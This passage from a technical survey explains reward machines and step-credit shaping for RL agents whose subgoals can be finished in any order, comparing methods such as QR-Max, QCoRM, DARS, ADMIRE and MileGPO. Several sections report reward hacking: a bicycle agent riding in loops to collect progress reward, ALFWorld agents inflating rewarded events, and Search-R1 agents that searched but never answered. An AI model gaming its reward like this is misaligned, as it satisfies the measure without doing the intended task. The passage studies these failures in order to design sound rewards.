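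The advantage disappeared in the Minecraft-like tasks. An agent following a fixed sequence got reasonable results after little training, but the agent with the partial-order plan did no better than the unrestricted one. Agents could easily undo earlier work by accident. For example, an agent that carried wood past a tool bench turned it into a plank, even if it needed the wood for something else. Illanes and colleagues then added a check that compared the current state with the plan and chose the next action accordingly. This helped the partial-order agent considerably, but it still didn't reach a high-quality policy.

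The other drawback arises before training, because the number of plans can grow exponentially. Varricchione and colleagues point out that high-level descriptions usually have few actions, and their tasks needed at most three plans. For larger tasks, they suggest a planner that returns a varied selection of good plans. The theorem still guarantees a result at least as good as that of any plan in the selection, but the agent may miss a better plan outside it.

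Planners can shorten the list by skipping any plan that only reorders the actions of an earlier one. Katz and Sohrabi report in *Who Needs These Operators Anyway* that the remaining sets were still large, and in some domains infinite, so they propose a different test for which plans to skip. Skipping reorderings suits a method that can recover the other orders from a partial order, but one partial order may not recover them all. In the earlier example of building both bridges, keeping only one sequence could lose half of the 20 valid orders.

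### Making large machines cheaper to learn

Several methods reduce the experience that a large reward machine requires. Toro Icarte and colleagues have the agent learn from each action as if it had taken that action in every machine state. Suppose a robot reaches the office before it has coffee. With ordinary learning, it learns only that going to the office didn't help it get coffee. Their method also works out what would have happened if the robot had been carrying coffee, so the robot learns the way to the office before it needs to go there. When the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action, the method still converges to an optimal policy.

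Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, separate the two things the agent has to learn. How the environment responds to an action doesn't depend on the machine state, so their algorithm, QR-Max, learns it only once. With S environment states, A actions and Q machine states, the amount of experience needed depends mainly on

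- S · A · Q · m if the agent learns every combination separately
- S · A · m + S · Q if it learns the environment and the machine separately.

Here *m* is the number of times the agent must try an action in a state before its estimate is reliable. The agent needs to observe each machine transition only once, because the machine is deterministic.

On a 41-by-41 grid with four moves and m = 10, going from a six-state machine to a 20-state one raises the count from 403,440 to 1,344,800 if the agent learns every combination. With QR-Max, the count rises from 77,326 to 100,860, or about 30%. In tests with five maps and seven reward machines, QR-Max needed a tenth to a hundredth as much experience as earlier methods. A maximally permissive machine is an ordinary reward machine, so it should benefit in the same way.

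*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) presents QCoRM, an algorithm designed for free subgoals. It learns one policy for each subgoal instead of one for each machine state. A separate table estimates how many steps remain if the agent does a given subgoal next, and the agent normally picks the subgoal with the lowest estimate. The purchase needs five policies, whereas learning one for each unfinished state of the ten-state machine would take nine. With ten free subgoals, QCoRM needs 12 policies instead of 1,025. The table can still grow with the machine, but each entry is a single number.

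When an agent learns each subgoal separately, the quickest way to finish one can leave it badly placed for the next. QCoRM therefore reduces the reward for a subgoal when the whole attempt takes longer than the best so far. When the researchers removed this adjustment, the agent settled on worse routes. They prove that, with the adjustment, QCoRM keeps the optimality guarantee of ordinary Q-learning, provided the agent uses a table of values rather than a neural network.

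In a delivery game with two to eight boxes, standard reward machines ran out of memory beyond five boxes, while QCoRM found an optimal route with eight. QCoRM was also the only method that taught a simulated two-legged robot to visit four positions in any order. With three positions, it learned more slowly at first than methods that reuse experience across machine states. The agent always started from the same position, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks where the best order depends on the starting point. Varricchione and colleagues' machine helped most on those tasks.

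QR-Max and QCoRM both make it cheaper to learn from a machine once a developer has built it. Neither shortens the list of plans.

### When the events are wrong

All these results assume that the labelling function reports events correctly. In a simulator, a developer can write this function from the program's internal data. For an agent that sees only images, *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model to detect the events.

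The language model writes a small machine for each independent subgoal, and the system combines them into one that accepts the subgoals in any order, so nobody has to list the orders. In the purchase example, the book, the pen and the address would each have a machine with two states, "not done" and "done". The combined machine would have eight states, one for each set of subgoals that could be finished between login and payment.

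A false detection can move the machine forward when nothing has happened, so the system keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of having just added the book. The detector recognizes 90% of real additions and falsely reports one in 5% of cases where nothing was added. If it reports an addition, the system assigns a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%, to the state with the book in the basket and the remaining 33% to the state without it.

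Real ordering requirements also protect against false detections. In one of the paper's examples, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task while the drawer is locked. A machine that accepted every order would lose this protection. Prerequisites that the environment already enforces are therefore useful to include, even though they would make no difference if every event were detected correctly.

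## Step credit when subgoals can be finished in any order

A developer can also use a reward machine's record of finished subgoals to reward progress at each step, not only success at the end, without favouring one valid order over another.

### Paying for each finished subgoal

The simplest such reward is the change in the fraction of finished subgoals. In the purchase, finishing each of the five subgoals raises the fraction by 0.2. An agent that has just logged in earns 0.2 for adding the book, adding the pen or setting the address, and nothing for trying to pay.

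The total doesn't depend on the order either. If Φₜ is the fraction after step t, the rewards over T steps add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The intermediate values cancel, so each of the six valid orderings earns a total of 1. An agent that takes the book out of the basket loses 0.2 and regains it by adding the book again, so it gains nothing from the detour. As before, items in a paid order still count as finished.

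If the reward function instead gave 0.2 for every addition and subtracted nothing for removals, an agent could add and remove the book ten times and collect 2, twice the total reward for the whole purchase. In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal while it learned to ride a bicycle, and it learned to ride in loops and collect the reward indefinitely.

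In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in ALFWorld, the household simulation. When they rewarded progress without penalizing lost progress, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. With penalties alone, the success rate stayed near 3%. Using both rewards and penalties avoided both failures.

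### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known failures of this kind to extra rewards that are not changes in a potential. A *potential*, Φ, is a number that measures progress in a state, such as the finished fraction. Their theorem covers extra rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Adding F to a task's reward doesn't change which policies are best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

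The proof of the first part uses the same cancellation as above. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀ · Φ(end) − Φ(start). Φ(start) is the same whatever the agent does. If γ is below 1 and the task goes on indefinitely, the first term approaches zero, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount.

For tasks that end and have no discounting, the lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formula with an exception for the absorbing state in which every attempt ends. That state has a single potential, so an agent that gives up after two of the five subgoals must lose its 0.4 credit when it stops. The finished fraction as described above doesn't deduct that credit.

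If the agent does give back its credit, the extra rewards add up to zero in every attempt, so they can help only through their timing. The agent would then learn nothing from them under a method such as GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The extra rewards can help only if the training method uses each step's reward separately.

Discounting can also break the cancellation if the reward formula omits γ. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), adding the book and removing it one step later yields 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.2 = +0.01. With the correct formula, the same loop yields about −0.02 when it starts from one finished subgoal.

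The potential must also depend only on the state. If progress depends on earlier events, the state has to record them, as a reward machine does.

### Credit that follows the dependency graph

The fraction of subgoals finished counts all subgoals equally, even when a later mistake undermines some of them. If an agent chooses a size and a colour for a lotion and then switches to a body wash, those choices are worth less, but the price limit it checked may still hold. Chen and colleagues' method, DARS, uses a dependency graph to tell these cases apart.

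A fixed rule for each type of task determines the shape of the graph. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, the requested features and options depend on the product type, while the price is independent. A language model reads each attempt after it ends, fills in the conditions that the task requires and marks three kinds of event at each step:

- *Verified:* the agent has established the condition.
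- *Broken:* a mistake has invalidated it.
- *Repaired:* the agent has corrected the mistake. The condition counts again only once a step verifies it, which can be the same step.

For M conditions, the potential is

Φ = (1/M) · Σ Sᵢ · wᵢ

Sᵢ is 1 if condition i is verified and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 1 if none of the condition's prerequisites is broken. Otherwise it is e^(−λd), where d is the number of arrows from the nearest broken prerequisite and λ sets how quickly credit fades. The step reward is the change in Φ, limited to between −κ and κ and multiplied by a constant.

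The paper's example has four conditions. The first two are independent, the third depends on both, and the fourth depends on the third. For instance, an agent might have to find a customer's address and the amount owed, write an invoice with both, and save it as a PDF. When all four conditions are verified, Φ is 1.

Suppose the agent then replaces the address with a wrong one. With λ = 1, the address counts for 0, the amount for 1, the invoice for e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and the PDF for e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so Φ falls to about 1.50/4, or 0.38. The table shows what happens if the agent corrects the mistake in two steps and the invoice and PDF are still right.

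| Event | Φ afterwards | Change | Reward with κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address broken | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.30 |
| Address repaired | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.30 |
| Address verified again | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.25 |

The last column shows how clipping breaks the shaping guarantee. Clipping cuts the single large loss by more than it cuts the two smaller gains, so the agent earns 0.25 for making a mistake and correcting it. Chen and colleagues clip step rewards to keep them on a similar scale to the final reward, and they don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

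Agents showed no sign of learning to exploit the gap. In 57,600 training attempts on ALFWorld, an agent broke and repaired the same condition in only 1.2% to 1.5% of cases, with no upward trend during training. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added.

Another oddity of the formula is that a second break can raise a condition's weight if it is closer to that condition than the first, because credit is lowest for the conditions furthest from a break. If the agent also spoils the invoice, the PDF is one arrow from a broken prerequisite instead of two, and its weight rises from 0.14 to 0.37. Φ still falls slightly, to 0.34, because the invoice no longer contributes to it. But if a second document also depended on the invoice, spoiling the invoice would raise Φ from 0.33 to 0.35, and the agent would earn a small reward for the second mistake.

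This should seldom matter in the tasks Chen and colleagues used. WebShop's graphs have only one level of dependencies, and in ALFWorld, a rule that uses the strongest reduction from any broken prerequisite gives the same potentials on 99.8% of graphs.

### Replacing the graph with a chain

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether representing independence helps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop in two ways, one using the dependency graph and the other using the same kinds of events but with the conditions arranged in a chain that followed the order of the agent's trajectory. In the chain, a mistake reduces the credit for everything after it, so a wrong colour can reduce the credit for a correct size.

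The baseline in the table, GiGPO, extends GRPO by also comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. DARS supplies the step rewards for this comparison and keeps the outcome reward. The task score gives partial credit for purchases that meet only some requirements.

| Training on WebShop (150 steps) | Success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO alone | 65.9% | 84.9% |
| DARS with a chain, κ = 0.3 | 49.0% | 61.1% |
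| DARS with the dependency graph, κ = 0.3 | 63.2% | 79.5% |
| DARS with the dependency graph, κ = 1 | 67.7% | 85.8% |

Using the chain instead of the graph lowered the success rate by 14.2 points and the task score by 18.4 points. The chain changed the rewards of only about one attempt in eight, but a quarter of the affected attempts lost more than half their credit. A second training run with the graph and κ = 0.3 reached a success rate of 63.0%, close to that of the first, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap.

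False dependencies clearly hurt results here, but the correct graph alone wasn't enough for DARS to beat GiGPO. In WebShop, opening a suitable product can satisfy six of eight conditions at once, and κ = 0.3 caps the reward for that step at 0.3 instead of 0.75. DARS beat GiGPO only when κ = 1 removed this limit. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same 256 tasks they used for their reported results, so the best setting's score may be inflated.

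The chain also follows whichever order the agent chose, so a valid order without mistakes earns full credit under either version. The experiment measures the harm from letting mistakes spread to independent subgoals, not the harm from requiring one order.

ALFWorld would have been poorly suited to this test because the steps for each object have to happen in a fixed order. To put a heated potato on a table, for example, the agent has to find it, pick it up, heat it and then put it down.

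An earlier reward, which used no graph and gave credit for the steps before an attempt's first mistake, showed a similar contrast. Compared with GiGPO, it raised success on ALFWorld by 3.2 points but lowered the task score on WebShop by 42 points, because agents earned credit for browsing correctly without buying anything.

### How quickly credit should fade

Varying the constant λ gives a range of rules, from removing credit only for the broken condition (λ = 0) to also removing credit for everything that depends on it (λ = ∞). The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after up to 150 training steps.

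| λ | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| ∞ | 84.2% |

In separate comparisons, λ = 1 outscored λ = 0, 92.0% to 86.0% with the same size of model and 98.6% to 95.2% with seven billion parameters. The value of λ affects only attempts in which dependent work follows an uncorrected mistake, about 2% to 12% of the total.

Partial credit may work better than none because dependent steps still contain useful work, or because it reduces the harm when the annotating model wrongly reports a mistake. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but such errors are common enough to matter. Reviewers checked 54 annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found major errors in 15% and minor ones in 22%. When the model annotated 1,000 failed attempts twice, it was much more consistent about verified conditions than about broken or repaired ones.

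In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when training models to write answers that a judge scores against a list of criteria, some of which depend on others. Citing evidence, for example, should earn less if the facts are wrong. Their method reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails, keeping 60% for a weak dependency and 20% for a strong one. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks. Ignoring dependencies gave 66.4, and removing all dependent credit gave 64.0.

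### Results on other tasks

DARS's advantage over GiGPO varied widely. The table shows success rates, except for Search-R1, in which an agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions. For that task, it shows the share of correct answers.

| Task and model size | GiGPO | DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| WebShop, 7B, from the start | 77.3% | 76.2% |
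| WebShop, 7B, further training of a GiGPO agent | 86.8% | 88.3% |
| Search-R1, 7B, new questions | 39.5% | 41.6% |

The ten-point gain in the first row is the paper's largest, but it depends on when training stopped. After 200 of the 500 steps, GiGPO scored 90.2% and DARS 91.0%. GiGPO then got worse while DARS eventually improved. Each ALFWorld result also comes from a single training run. Chen and colleagues evaluated the trained agents several times, but those evaluations don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

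The small drop in the third row is within the uncertainty of the evaluation, and DARS raised the task score there by 2.1 points. In another WebShop experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with DARS had a success rate five points higher than the GiGPO agent's after 150 steps, but the GiGPO agent had caught up by step 200. DARS may therefore help the agent learn faster without improving its final success rate. On competition mathematics, adding DARS to two other training methods raised one's average score by 1.9 points and lowered the other's by 0.4, though a single score could vary by about five points.

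### Agents that searched without answering

On Search-R1, training with credit from the graph alone eventually failed. The graph was a chain of facts to find, ending in the answer. Accuracy peaked at 36.9% after 80 training steps. From step 330, the agent made three searches for every validation question, never answered, and scored 0%.

Repeated searches earned no new credit, unlike the loop with the book. But the agent could find the facts, keep most of the potential and stop there. In tasks without discounting, the shaping theorem requires the agent to lose its credit at the end, which didn't happen here.

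Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward of 0.5 for an answer that the evidence supports, and penalties of 0.3 for an unsupported answer and 0.8 for never giving a supported one. Only the combination of these terms and credit from the graph beat GiGPO. With these terms alone, the agent stopped searching and answered only 24.6% of questions correctly.

### Coverage and satisfied orderings

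Some other ways of defining progress bring back the dependence on order. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes the reward used in TopoVerus, which trains a model to repair computer-checked proofs about programs. A proof about a loop needs *invariants*, statements that hold at the start of every pass through the loop, and some can be proved only with the help of others. In a search through a sorted list, for example, the proof must establish that the search stays within the list before it can establish anything about the values on either side.

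The researchers work out these dependencies from a correct proof by finding which sets of invariants hold up on their own. If two invariants need each other, the reward ignores their order. The reward for structure is

(share of the invariants included) × (share of the required orderings satisfied)

The second factor counts only orderings between invariants that the model included, so leaving out an invariant lowers only the first factor. The model also gets 1 point if the proof checker accepts the proof, but its total score is 0 if it changes the program instead of the proof.

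The table compares this reward with the finished fraction and with a matcher that goes through a fixed list of milestones, using the purchase with its five subgoals and seven required orderings. The next part describes the matcher.

| Agent's order | Finished fraction | Coverage × orderings | Fixed list L A B S P |
|---|---|---|---|
| L A B S P | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| L S B A P | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| L A S P B (pays before adding the pen) | 1 | 0.86 | 3 of 5 |

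If any payment counts as finished, the finished fraction does not reflect the mistake in the last row. The second column penalizes the mistake only slightly.

The model solved 53.7% of 471 proof problems on the first attempt when its reward came mainly from the proof checker, and 61.6% when the structural reward was added. The rate rose from 58.6% to 69.9% on the largest set, in which the programs have obscured variable names, but fell from 26.7% to 20.0% on a set of 15 problems. Sun and colleagues didn't test coverage without orderings, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the model gained from learning the order.

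### Milestones matched by text

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, a reward for phone agents. A language model reads one of the agent's own successful attempts and lists its key events, such as "Search button clicked", as milestones. If the agent later finds a better route, the language model updates the list.

A second model compares the text describing each action with the next milestone on the list. If they are similar enough, the agent earns the similarity score as a reward, and the matcher moves on to the following milestone. In successful attempts, only these matching steps earn milestone credit. In failed attempts, every step earns credit equal to the share of milestones reached, and matching steps earn a bonus.

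Because the matcher checks only for the next milestone, it penalizes valid orders just as a reward machine built from one sequence does. With the list L A B S P, an agent that follows L S B A P gets credit for two of the five milestones, while the agent from the table, which paid too early, gets credit for three. The correct agent still receives the outcome reward, but a failed attempt that used its order would receive too little credit for its progress.

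Text similarity could lead to the opposite mistake. "Add the pen to the basket" is worded much like "Add the book to the basket", so a low similarity threshold might accept one for the other.

Even so, the milestones helped. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model completed 44.0% of tasks with ADMIRE and 39.7% with outcome-only rewards. With GRPO, success rose from 50.0% to 57.0% on WebShop and from 75.8% to 78.1% on ALFWorld. Zheng and colleagues didn't test accepting any milestone in the frontier, so it's unknown how much the fixed order lowers success.

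Fixed lists written by people were nearly as good. They led to 41.4% on AndroidWorld and did better than the adaptive lists on a second benchmark, 63.0% to 61.1%.

A similar risk arises when ordinary code tracks progress. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tracker to reward progress on subgoals and penalize actions that don't fit the current phase of the task. This avoids a language model's errors during training, but it penalizes correct actions if the phases follow a usual order that the task doesn't require.

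### Milestones found by comparing attempts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judges progress without a written list or a language model. It has the agent attempt each task eight times and merges identical observations into one graph. States on successful routes become possible milestones. States that appear only in failed attempts become *traps* if several attempts reach them or one attempt keeps returning to them.

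A milestone scores higher if attempts that reach it succeed more often than average, if many successful attempts pass through it, and if it has many connections in the graph. The method then raises the scores of milestones supported by local evidence, such as when the step into the milestone led to success more often than other steps from the same state. An action earns credit if it moves the agent closer to a milestone and loses credit if it moves the agent closer to a trap. It also receives a reward based on the distance to the goal.

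No order is fixed in advance, but more common orders can receive more credit. Suppose four attempts at the purchase succeed. After login, three add the book first and one sets the address first. Both resulting states always led to success, but three times as many successes passed through the state with only the book added. All else equal, that state becomes the stronger milestone, and training favours adding the book first.

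The method also doesn't subtract credit when an agent moves away from a milestone, so an agent that leaves one and returns can earn credit for the return. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this "one-sided credit rule" doesn't have the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The traps offer some protection, because a state that an agent keeps revisiting becomes a trap if no successful attempt reaches it.

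| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO (distance to the goal only) | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones and traps with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO, with local evidence | 94.6% | 78.6% |

With equal weights, the discovered milestones did slightly worse than no milestones. Successful routes include detours and habits as well as necessary steps, and the milestones improved results only when the method weighted each state by the evidence for it. The WebShop gain is also less certain than it looks, because the GraphGPO paper reports 78.65% for its own version, about the same as MileGPO.
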